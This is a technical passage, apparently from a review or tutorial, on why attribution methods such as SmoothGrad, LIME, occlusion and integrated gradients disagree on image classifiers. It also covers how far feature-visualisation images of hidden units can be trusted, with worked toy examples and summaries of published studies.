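| SmoothGrad noise $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad score | LIME kernel width $\nu$ | LIME score |
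|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.50 | No limit | 0.50 |

As the kernel narrows, the input with both features removed loses its weight and LIME's score falls towards 0. An analyst who compared SmoothGrad at $\sigma = 0.1$ with LIME at $\nu = 2$ would report a large disagreement, and one who chose the narrow setting for both would report none. The two columns have the same upper limit for this function, but will not in general.

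Kernel width matters much less on a real photograph, where most altered images get similar weights. Changing the probability that each patch stays on alters the neighbourhood much more. If that probability is $p$ and all images have equal weight, LIME's score for either wheel is exactly $1 - p$. The score is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.1 at $p = 0.9$, and it approaches occlusion's score of 0 as $p$ approaches 1. If LIME's scores on a photograph also approach occlusion's as $p$ increases, the neighbourhood caused the gap. Testing high values of $p$ requires more samples, because each patch is then missing from only a few images.

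Han and colleagues ran similar sweeps for gradient-based methods on one of their life-expectancy networks. As the theory predicts, SmoothGrad's scores converged to the plain gradient, and integrated gradients' scores converged to gradient times input.

Sometimes the gradient is steep but removing the feature doesn't change the output. Han and colleagues give the example of a sine function that is zero at both the input and the baseline. For instance, $\sin(\pi x)$ has a slope of $-\pi$ at $x = 1$, but occlusion and LIME return 0 because they only compare $x = 1$ with $x = 0$, where the outputs are equal. Integrated gradients also returns 0, because its scores must add up to the difference between those outputs. Reducing $x$ from 1 to 0 in steps shows why the methods disagree, since the output rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ before returning to 0.

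### Fine-grained gradient noise

Small ripples in the network's output can dominate its gradient. For example, if $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$, changing $x$ from 1 to a baseline of zero lowers the output by 0.99, and the ripple hardly affects this difference. But the slope is $1 + 2\cos(200x)$, which varies between −1 and 3. If $x$ is a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of about four of the 255 brightness steps is enough to take the slope from one extreme to the other.

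Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse this effect by writing the network's output as a sum of waves. The frequency $\omega$ of a wave is how often the output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes. It is not the fineness of a pattern in the picture, although they find that networks often treat fine patterns as high-frequency features. Taking the derivative multiplies the height of each wave by $2\pi\omega$, so it amplifies fast waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies it by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2)$, which suppresses them. Together they act as a band-pass filter with the weight

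$$2\pi\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

This weight is largest at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$, so halving the noise doubles the frequency that the map emphasises. In the example, noise of 0.02 cuts the ripple's contribution to the slope from 2 to less than 0.001. The score is then 1, close to the drop from removing the feature.

Maps at different noise levels can therefore contradict each other, and Mehrpanah and colleagues show photographs for which a ResNet-50's maps differ visibly between noise levels. They recommend averaging the maps over many noise levels. The average is more stable, but the separate maps are more useful for diagnosis because averaging hides the noise level at which the disagreement begins.

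Much of their analysis concerns a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. The filter argument looks wrong for this variant, because squared slopes can't cancel the way positive and negative slopes do in an ordinary average. In the example, the average squared slope approaches 3 as the noise grows, and the ripple accounts for 2 of the 3. Squaring may have other advantages, but it doesn't remove fast waves as ordinary averaging does.

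Graininess in a gradient map reflects sharp transitions in what the network computes, so it is not a computational error either. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that were identical except for their activation function. One version used ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and the others used smoothed versions of it. The sharper the bend in the function, the grainier the gradient maps were on average, across three image datasets and ten random starts for each. A smoothed map therefore describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference an "explanation gap" and measure it by comparing how much fine detail the original and smoothed maps contain. A small gap doesn't show that the smoothed map is faithful, because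 the two maps could contain equal detail in different places.

To test whether a noisy gradient caused the disagreement, an analyst can add imperceptible noise to several copies of the photograph and compute the gradient at each. If the summed score of the disputed patch keeps changing sign, the plain gradient is unreliable for any question about larger changes. The analyst can then raise the noise level, or filter the fine detail out of the gradient map, and check whether the map comes closer to LIME or occlusion. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports that filtering out high frequencies raised the explainability scores of gradient-based methods to the level of black-box methods. That makes noise a plausible cause of many mismatches, but the scores don't measure whether the filtered maps agree with the perturbation-based ones.

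### Baselines and unnatural inputs

When part of a picture is covered, the network may respond to whatever fills the gap. Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well several fillings remove an object. They covered the bird in 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier still identified the species. It was right for 92 per cent of the original photographs, 26 per cent when the bird was blurred, 13 per cent when it was replaced with grey, 9 per cent when it was replaced with a background painted by a generative network, and 4 per cent when it was replaced with random noise. The classifier may have identified some species from the surroundings, since habitat is a clue, but that can't explain why it was right twice as often with blur as with grey.

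In a separate set of 2,000 photographs, the network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32 when the entire image was blurred. If that blurred image is the baseline, integrated gradients on the probability can explain only the rise from 0.32, no matter how important the coarse shapes that remain after blurring were. Running the network once on the baseline image is enough to detect this.

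Grey fillings cause a different problem. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 altered images that LIME generated from 200 photographs. The classifier assigned about a fifth of them to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom. With painted backgrounds instead of grey, the predicted classes were almost evenly spread. In one photograph of a freight car, hiding part of the car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39, but greying out patches of the background while the car stayed visible lowered it to 0.003. LIME would attribute that drop to the background, although the strange grey mosaic may well be the cause.

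*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* shows how much the choice of filling can change an explanation map. It compared five fillings on the same network by covering parts of satellite radar images and measuring how the network's confidence in the flooded area changed outside the covered patch.

| Filling | What the maps showed |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image channel | Land as important in nearly every scene, more so than water |
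| Average value of land | Sometimes water as evidence for flooding and sometimes as evidence against it |
| Value drawn from the surroundings | Similar to the average value of land |
| Patch from another image | Similar to the average value of land, with stronger contrasts |
| The same pixels, shuffled | Shorelines and narrow rivers |

Water looks dark in radar images, so the lowest value resembles water. Covering land with that value tests how the network would respond if there were a pool of water there. Covering water with the average value of land tests how it would respond if the water were missing. Both tests are sensible, but they measure different effects, so it would be misleading to read their maps as the same measure of which regions matter.

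The two-class task probably makes this problem worse, because any filling is likely to resemble either land or water. A classifier with 1,000 classes has more ways to respond to an odd patch, though the jigsaw puzzles show that such a patch can still cause a wrong prediction.

The simplest check is to look at which classes the network predicts for LIME's altered images. If one unrelated class keeps appearing, the filling is part of the cause. Repeating both methods with a second filling then shows which scores depend on the choice of filling. A background painted by a generator is a good choice for hiding a single object, but it is not neutral. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and used the generator to paint everything else, it put feathers and beaks in the background. LIME hides about half the patches at a time, so the generator may often have a similar task.

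### Patch size, signs and sampling noise

Larger patches tend to get larger scores. In the flood study, scores shrank as the squares went from a sixteenth of the image to about one part in 4,000. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its score doesn't separate the river's effect from theirs. Researchers can test for this by removing each half of the disputed patch separately, then both together. If the halves have opposite effects that nearly cancel, the methods may disagree only because one of them scored the whole patch. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the halves interact.

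Methods can disagree because of the signs of their scores, even when they highlight the same regions. Tomsett and colleagues compared two methods whose scores are never negative with two that also give negative scores, removing pixels in order from the lowest score to the highest. For the methods with negative scores, this first removed the pixels that counted most strongly against the class. Both of these methods did worse than a random order, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

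An attribution's sign can also depend on how much the method changes the input. If the target rises as a feature fades in and then falls slightly near full strength, the slope at the photograph is negative even though the feature's total contribution is positive. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that the sign of the averaged gradient in integrated gradients can change with the length of the path. The quickest way to check whether signs explain a disagreement is to score the agreement once with signed values and once with absolute values, which requires no further runs of the network.

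Sampling noise is easy to detect by rerunning LIME with a new random seed. Agarwal and Nguyen did this five times for each of 1,000 photographs, with 500 altered images per run, and the maps changed from run to run. They trace much of the instability to the grey filling. When nearly every altered image gets a probability close to zero, only a few of the 500 give any information about the patches. Painted backgrounds made the maps more stable on average, although plain LIME was more stable for many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects. So if LIME is still unstable with more samples, the filling is the next thing to check.

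### Why deletion tests rarely settle the matter

Which of two methods a deletion test favours depends on how the test removes features. In the earlier example of two investments, the result can change even though the function and the two rankings stay the same. A test that sets each investment to zero favours the contribution method, because losing the larger investment costs more, whereas a test that changes each investment by one unit favours the sensitivity method, because the smaller investment grows faster.

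Han and colleagues found the same reversal when they ran perturbation tests on trained networks. Contribution methods did better when the test used zeros, and sensitivity methods did better when it used noise. This held on both datasets, whether the test altered the most or the least important features. Such a test is circular because it favours methods that use the same perturbations as the test.

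Deletion tests can also rank the same methods differently. Tomsett and colleagues tested sensitivity maps, gradient times input, a version of SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network, with an edge detector as a control. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst.

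The edge detector did well because it ranks large areas of plain colour as unimportant, and filling these with the average colour removes little information. Changing the pixels along an edge to one colour often leaves the edge visible. This helps explain why deep Taylor decomposition, which resembles an edge map, did poorly when the important pixels were replaced first.

Tomsett and colleagues also measured how consistently each test ranked the methods across images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded. A method's average rank is therefore a poor guide to which of two maps to trust for one photograph. Low consistency does not prove that a test is wrong, because different methods may be better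 on different images. The experiment covered one network and one dataset, and the team presents it as an illustration that such tests can fail, not as a general estimate of how often they do.

The flood study ran into both problems. Its first deletion test added Gaussian noise, and the network classified the noisy regions as water regardless of what they originally showed. A second version replaced land with the average value of water and vice versa, but still no filling was best overall. Maps made with shuffled pixels scored well in scenes with small patches of water, possibly because shuffling broke up the shorelines and so happened to mark the right places.

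Some researchers retrain the network on altered images so that the fillings are no longer unfamiliar. The test then describes a different network, and *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* notes that this raises doubts about faithfulness to the original. The paper proposes comparing the features that affect the prediction with those that affect the explanation. This measure covers random superpixels, with 5,000 masks per image, so it also depends on the choice of filling.

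### When both methods are right

Two scores contradict each other only if they give different values for the same measurement. A plain gradient of zero means that a tiny change to the patch has no effect. A LIME score of 0.5 means that switching the patch on raises the target by 0.5 on average across images in which other patches are also missing. Both statements are true for the wheels, so the two scores don't contradict each other there.

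Direct measurements can show whether LIME's score for superpixel B is wrong. LIME with equal weights estimates the average effect of adding B to images in which a random half of the other superpixels are on. The analyst can measure this effect on a few hundred new images. If the average is 0.05, LIME's score is correct, and the gradient-type score of 0.25 may also be correct because it can measure a different effect. Integrated gradients, for example, describes what B adds as the whole picture fades in from the baseline. If the new average is 0.25, LIME's score of 0.05 is wrong, probably because LIME used too few samples or the software has a fault.

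Results that violate a mathematical guarantee also suggest an error. If SmoothGrad and a linear fit to the same noise still differ after many more samples, or if integrated gradients scores still don't add up to the change in the model's output from baseline to input after many more steps, the code is probably wrong.

Once the errors are fixed, the analyst chooses the method that fits the question. The plain gradient suits questions about tiny changes to the pixels. For questions about what would happen if an object were absent, replacing the object with a realistic background and reporting the result is better than relying on either map.

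### The checks in order of cost

The checks that need no new runs of the network come first. The run counts assume 60 superpixels and LIME's default of 1,000 altered images.

1. Compare the settings: the class, the class score or probability, the baseline, and whether each method measures sensitivity or contribution. This costs nothing.
2. Sum the pixel scores within each patch, then score the agreement with signed and with absolute values. This uses only the existing scores.
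3. Run the network once on the baseline image. Check that the target is low there and that the scores from integrated gradients add up correctly.
4. Remove the disputed patch from the photograph, and add it to the baseline image. Two more runs show whether its effect depends on the other patches.
5. Remove the disputed patch together with each of the other patches in turn, which takes 59 runs, and then with larger random groups. A joint drop much larger than the sum of the separate drops points to redundancy.
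6. Compute the gradient at 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph, and repeat at several noise levels. Unstable signs at the lowest level point to fine-grained noise.
7. Repeat LIME with a new random seed, and look at the classes that the network predicts for the altered images. This takes 1,000 runs and tests for sampling noise and unnatural fillings together.
8. Repeat LIME with 70 and then 90 per cent of the patches on, using more samples at the higher setting. Scores that move towards those of occlusion point to the size of the neighbourhood.
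9. Repeat both methods with a second filling, and then with finer and coarser patches. These are the most expensive checks, because every change requires a new run of the whole comparison.

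## Testing the optimised image of a hidden unit against perturbations

We can't determine what a network's hidden units respond to from attributions of its output, because two networks can compute the same output using very different hidden units. Here are two small networks with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| | Unit $h_1$ | Unit $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | $h_1 + h_2$ |
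| Network B | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$ | $(h_1 + h_2)/3$ |

If neither input is negative, the units of network B add up to $3x_1 + 3x_2$, so both networks output $x_1 + x_2$. Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values then each give the same scores for both networks' outputs, as long as the baseline and the altered inputs aren't negative either. But the claim "$h_1$ detects feature 1" is true of A and false of B, where $h_1$ also responds to feature 2. So even if all the methods agree about the output, we can't tell from their scores which network we have.

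The remedy is to make $h_1$ the target. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, both integrated gradients and occlusion give its two features scores of 1 and 0 in network A, and 2 and 1 in network B. These scores do not show whether the unit matters to the output.

A channel in a convolutional network has one activation for each position in the image, so the analyst must also decide whether the target is the activation at one position or the average over all positions. A gradient map of one position and an occlusion map of the average may disagree simply because their targets differ.

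### How activation maximisation works

An attribution explains a unit's activation on one photograph. People who want a general description of the unit often use an optimised image instead, which they obtain by *activation maximisation*, also called feature visualisation. The algorithm searches for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[h(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $h(x)$ is the unit's activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, called a *regulariser*, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the search, which works as follows.

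1. Freeze the network's weights and start from an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of $h(x) - \lambda R(x)$ with respect to every pixel.
3. Move all the pixels a small step $\epsilon$ along that gradient: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \partial\big(h(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big)/\partial x_t$.
4. Repeat until the activation passes a threshold or the steps run out. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps for hidden channels in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

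The search uses the same derivatives as a saliency map, but follows them far from the starting image. It finds an image that no small change can improve, though a very different image may activate the unit more strongly.

With no penalty, the result is usually high-frequency noise. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the class "bell pepper" that strongly activates the class unit and looks nothing like a pepper. Researchers have therefore developed many ways of steering the search towards images people can recognise:

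- **Smoothness penalties** discourage extreme pixel values or large differences between neighbouring pixels.
- **Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step. This favours patterns that still excite the unit after a small movement.
- **Frequency methods** describe the image as a sum of waves and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. A widely used version by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert from 2017 boosts the coarse waves. MACO, from Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only the waves' positions.
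- **Learned priors** use a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. The algorithm searches for an input to this generator that makes it produce an image the unit responds to strongly.

### How the regulariser can supply the picture

Any of these aids can put something in the picture that doesn't come from the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by treating the optimised image as the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(h(x) - \lambda R(x))$. The penalty therefore acts as a prior assumption about which images are likely.

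The two small networks show how far this can go. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty is their total brightness, $R = x_1 + x_2$. For $h_1$ in network A with $\lambda = 0.5$, the search maximises

$$x_1 - 0.5(x_1 + x_2) = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$$

For $h_1$ in network B with $\lambda = 1.5$, it maximises

$$2x_1 + x_2 - 1.5(x_1 + x_2) = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$$

The two searches are identical, and both end with feature 1 fully on and feature 2 off. An analyst who tuned the penalty for each network until the picture looked clean could easily conclude that both units detect only feature 1. With no penalty, the picture for network B shows both features.

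Regularisers used in practice also lower the activation that the optimised image reaches. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one at a time while visualising the class scores of a vision transformer. The images reached an average score of about 5 with random cropping and added noise, and 11.7 without either, but those made without them looked less like natural images.

Learned priors carry the greatest risk because a good generator can produce a convincing object for almost any unit. Fel and colleagues avoid them because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the problem but offer some evidence that the generator doesn't always dominate. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels and visualised it with a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The optimised images had the swapped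 colours, so at least the colours came from the classifier.

Measuring the unit's activation on the finished picture is a necessary check, but it doesn't show how much of the picture's content is due to the unit. Zhou and colleagues generated pictures for one hidden feature while steering them towards a text prompt with increasing force. The activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content of the pictures changed considerably. Many different pictures can excite a unit about equally, so something other than the unit determines which one we see.

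Another risk is that the image activates other units more than the target unit. Nguyen and colleagues mention that an image optimised for "hartebeest", an antelope, will probably also strongly activate the unit for "impala". The image may then show what antelopes have in common rather than what distinguishes the target unit.

### Connecting the picture to real photographs

An optimised image gives no scores to the parts of a photograph, so the measures of agreement for attributions don't apply to it. A comparison needs some intermediate step:

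- **Occlusion.** Cover parts of real photographs, record the unit's activation, and test whether someone who has seen the optimised image can predict which covering lowers it most.
- **Natural images.** Find the photographs that excite the unit most and compare them with the optimised image.
- **The unit's own maps.** Compute a gradient map and an occlusion map of the unit's activation on the same photograph, and check whether the regions they highlight contain the pattern in the optimised image.

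Nguyen and colleagues used optimised images to make a correct prediction about a real photograph, although their target was a whole sentence instead of a hidden unit. They synthesised images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds, which suggested that the network could produce the caption without a bird in the image. When they edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

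The procedure is sound because the optimised image suggested a hypothesis that altering a real input could have refuted. But a test on one photograph can't show how often predictions made this way succeed.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared optimised images with regions of real photographs that strongly excited the same hidden units, in a network trained to recognise scenes. People had labelled the regions with words such as "lighthouse". The optimised image and the labelled regions often supported the same description of a unit, but sometimes the optimised image added to it. For example, one unit that appeared to detect television screens also responded to the people on them. Zeiler and Fergus had tested unit visualisations by covering the matching region, but only on three photographs. Neither comparison measured how often a description based on a picture would be wrong.

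### Natural images are better examples

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well people can predict a hidden unit's activation from its optimised images. The target was the average activation of a channel in Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw reference images for the channel, which were either optimised images made with the 2017 method or photographs with extreme activations. They then had to choose which of two new photographs had the higher activation. One excited the channel strongly and the other very little.

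In the main experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82 per cent with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, it was close to chance (50 per cent). Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. In another experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 65 per cent with a single optimised image and 73 per cent with a single photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and accuracy was only slightly higher for channels that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret.

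So optimised images contain information about hidden units. But the task can't show whether people learned what causes the activation. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes, and all its reference photographs show dogs' faces. A participant who thinks the channel detects whole faces would still correctly choose the photograph with a dog in it. Reference photographs may also have an advantage partly because the correct answer tends to resemble them as a whole.

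Supporters of optimised images claim an advantage in this situation. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the common argument that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what correlates with it. If so, someone who has seen the optimised image should know that covering the eyes matters more than covering the ears.

### Predicting which occlusion matters

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim directly, again on Inception V1. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and covered part of it with a 90-by-90-pixel square, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They tried every position and kept two copies, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine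 reference images and then chose the copy they thought excited the channel more.

The experiment compared five kinds of reference, with 50 online participants for each. The channels came from nine layers.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with all but the most important patch blurred | 66–67% |

The optimised images helped participants more than having no references, but no more than the alternatives did, and the improvement was small in absolute terms. If participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, the rise from 60 to 67 per cent accuracy would mean that they knew the answer in 34 per cent of trials instead of 20 per cent. The two lead researchers also took the test, and their accuracy was only one to six percentage points higher than that of the online participants.

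Simple rules that used no information about the channel did almost as well. Always keeping the main object visible gave 63 per cent accuracy, and so did always covering the region with less variation in colour. The second rule works partly because a square of average colour barely changes a plain region. LIME has the same weakness with mean-colour patches.

Photographs lost their advantage in this task, where both choices came from the same photograph. This fits the idea that photographs had helped people recognise the right kind of scene in the earlier experiment. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

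The test measures the optimised image and the person's interpretation of it together, so the results do not show that the images themselves were wrong. People did no better when they were instead given nine other photographs, blurred except for the patch that occlusion had identified as most important for the channel. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in the channels or the task. A large square can cover several things at once, and some channels may have no pattern that people can easily name. Accuracy varied a lot between channels, and was higher when the effects of the two squares differed more.

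Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 174 participants on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two. People who saw MACO's images predicted the effect of the square significantly better than people who saw images from the 2017 method. The 2017 images did not help people do significantly better than those who saw no images. This is good evidence that the way the image is made matters. But every unit in the study was a class score, which the class name already describes, so the result doesn't show that MACO would help with a hidden channel, where a description is most needed.

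### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods produce much clearer pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects the patches of real images that activate a hidden unit most, then optimises a new image until the activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those for the patches, instead of making the unit's activation as high as possible. It also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. Without this weighting, grass might appear in the picture of a unit that responds to animals' ears, only because animals often stand on grass.

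In a study with 58 participants, people rated how closely pictures of hidden units matched image patches that strongly excited those units. VITAL's pictures received far more high ratings than MACO's. But this comparison favours VITAL, because VITAL optimises its pictures to resemble such patches inside the network. The ratings don't show whether the pictures reveal anything about the unit that the patches don't, or whether anyone could use the pictures to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph.

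Görgün and colleagues also tested whether a network correctly classifies pictures generated to represent its own classes. ResNet50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, but only 29 per cent of MACO's. This seems hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who made MACO pictures for a related network, ResNetV2, and found that six other networks correctly classified between 82 and 97 per cent of them. The teams used different networks and picture sizes, so picture quality may depend heavily on such settings. Tests of a method's pictures should therefore report the settings as well as the method's name.

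Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps, and push each step towards a higher activation. They tested 100 learned features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Each feature is a combination of neurons, found by a second network and meant to respond to a single concept. They adjusted each method to produce similar activations. Four people, who weren't told which method made the pictures, then rated how clearly each set of four conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.9 for the new method, 1.9 for MACO and 2.0 for a method that steers a generator with text prompts.

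Matching the activations was an improvement because it rules out the possibility that the clearer pictures didn't activate the feature. But a diffusion model tends to draw recognisable things, so we would expect its pictures to get higher ratings even for features that correspond to no clear concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images could hide unnatural patterns that the model being explained responds to. Using the same 100 features in Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task would show whether the clearer pictures also lead to better predictions.

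### Gradient and occlusion maps of a unit

Two maps of the same unit can be compared without human interpretation. A unit's activation is a function of the image, as a class score is, so the pairs of methods that must agree for a class score must also agree for a unit, and a fair comparison needs the same precautions.

Few studies of this kind seem to cover large numbers of hidden units, but the newer visualisation methods already use gradient-type scores. MACO averages the gradients from all the steps of the search to mark the parts of the picture that mattered most, and makes the rest transparent. Adding this mask did not significantly change how well participants predicted the effect of an occlusion. VITAL uses relevance scores from a backward pass to classify the grass as irrelevant to the ear unit. Covering the grass in a few photographs and recording the ear unit's activation would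 test that classification directly.

### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

An optimised image could excite a unit through different intermediate channels than natural images do. It would then correctly show what excites the unit but be a poor guide to how the unit works on photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in an ordinary Inception V1 network, using pictures from the 2017 method.

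They chose class units because we know what these should respond to. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a photograph of a class and those for the optimised image of the same class. They then rescaled the correlation so that 1 means the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are.

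The similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the early and middle layers, the activations for a visualisation of a cat class were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

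A value below 1 is not necessarily a fault. Photographs of aeroplanes share a blue sky as well as wings, so a picture that showed only the wings would correctly be less similar to the photographs than they are to one another. Differences in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, are also easy to justify. Values near 0 are harder to justify in layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects, because the cause of the class score should be visible there.

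The test can be adapted to a hidden unit by replacing the photographs of one class with photographs that strongly excite the unit, and examining only the layers before it. The result will be less informative for VITAL, which already optimises its pictures to match natural images in some of those layers. It would be fairer to test VITAL on layers that its optimisation didn't use.

### What the maximum leaves open

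Even a perfect optimised image gives information about only one point of the unit's function, so better images can't remove every problem. Geirhos and colleagues prove that little follows from such an image. They assume an ideal case in which the user receives the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, along with both activations, and must predict the activation on a new image.

Guessing halfway between a unit's minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another possible unit that has exactly the same extreme images and activations but behaves differently enough to rule out a smaller guaranteed error. The pictures can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to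 the maximum or the minimum.

In Network B, for example, both units have their minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and their maximum of 3 at $(1,1)$ on inputs between 0 and 1, so their ideal pictures are identical. At $(1,0)$, however, $h_1 = 2$, which is closer to the maximum, and $h_2 = 1$, which is closer to the minimum. We can't tell from the pictures which unit has the higher activation there.

These units are linear on the inputs in question, which shows that simplicity alone isn't enough. Geirhos and colleagues find that a guarantee exists for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input. A weaker guarantee exists if the user knows that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, because images near the maximum must then also have high activations. Activations in real networks can change steeply over short distances, so this weaker guarantee will rarely help.

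The theorem is about guarantees, and a worst-case unit may be unlike any that training produces. People in the experiments predicted activations better with pictures than without them, but their success must have depended on further assumptions, such as that a unit that responds to a dog's eye in one image will respond to a dog's eye in another. Occlusion can test those assumptions because it measures the unit's activation on inputs other than the one that maximises it.

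### Units that respond to several patterns

A unit that responds to more than one pattern can produce a complete mismatch between its optimised image and its attributions, with no error in any of them. Consider a unit with inputs between 0 and 1 and the activation

$$h = \max(x_1,\ 0.5\,x_2)$$

The hidden unit responds fully to feature 1 and at half strength to feature 2. Its highest possible activation is 1, which it reaches only when feature 1 is present. Adding feature 2 then doesn't change the activation, so even a tiny penalty on brightness removes feature 2 and leaves only feature 1 in the optimised image.

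The table gives the attributions on three real inputs, with a zero baseline. The scores in each cell are for features 1 and 2.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Activation | Gradient times input | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

At $(0,1)$, the gradient and occlusion both attribute the unit's activation only to feature 2, which doesn't appear in the optimised image. The image and the attributions are both correct, because the image shows what excites the unit most and the attributions show what excited it on this input. But the image isn't a full description of the unit, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the unit detects only feature 1.

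The two attributions also differ at $(1,1)$, because feature 2 determines the activation once feature 1 is removed. The activation falls only to 0.5, so occlusion gives feature 1 half the score that the gradient does. A gap like this may mean that another pattern can also activate the unit.

Repeating the search from different random images often doesn't reveal the other pattern. If the starting values are mid-grey noise between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, then $x_1$ is at least 0.4 while $0.5\,x_2$ is at most 0.3. The gradient therefore always points towards feature 1, and every run ends with the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often converge to similar results. Getting similar results is therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one preferred pattern.

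Looking only at the photographs with the highest activations can also miss feature 2. Suppose a collection contains 100 photographs with only feature 1 and 1,000 with only feature 2, each at full strength. The top nine will all show feature 1, even though feature 2 accounts for five sixths of the unit's total activation across the collection. Photographs with intermediate activations would show feature 2.

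The pattern that appears can also depend on how strongly a method favours high activation. The method of Zhou and colleagues aims to draw each image $x$ with a probability proportional to $p(x)\exp(\beta h(x))$, where $p(x)$ is how common the image is and $\beta$ sets how strongly high activation is favoured. Applied to this collection, it would show feature 1 in about 21 per cent of its pictures at $\beta = 2$ and in about 90 per cent at $\beta = 9$. Both sets are valid, and comparing several strengths describes the unit better than choosing one.

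Real units behave like this too. Nguyen and colleagues mention one that responds to both human and lion faces. They describe several ways to make optimised images more varied, including adding noise at every step and penalising similarity to a previous image. It is hard to decide how different the images should be, because a strong enough penalty will produce variety even if the unit responds to only one pattern. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead searches for varied images that keep a hidden unit's activation high, to show which changes the unit tolerates. Its results for hidden units appear to be mainly visual examples.

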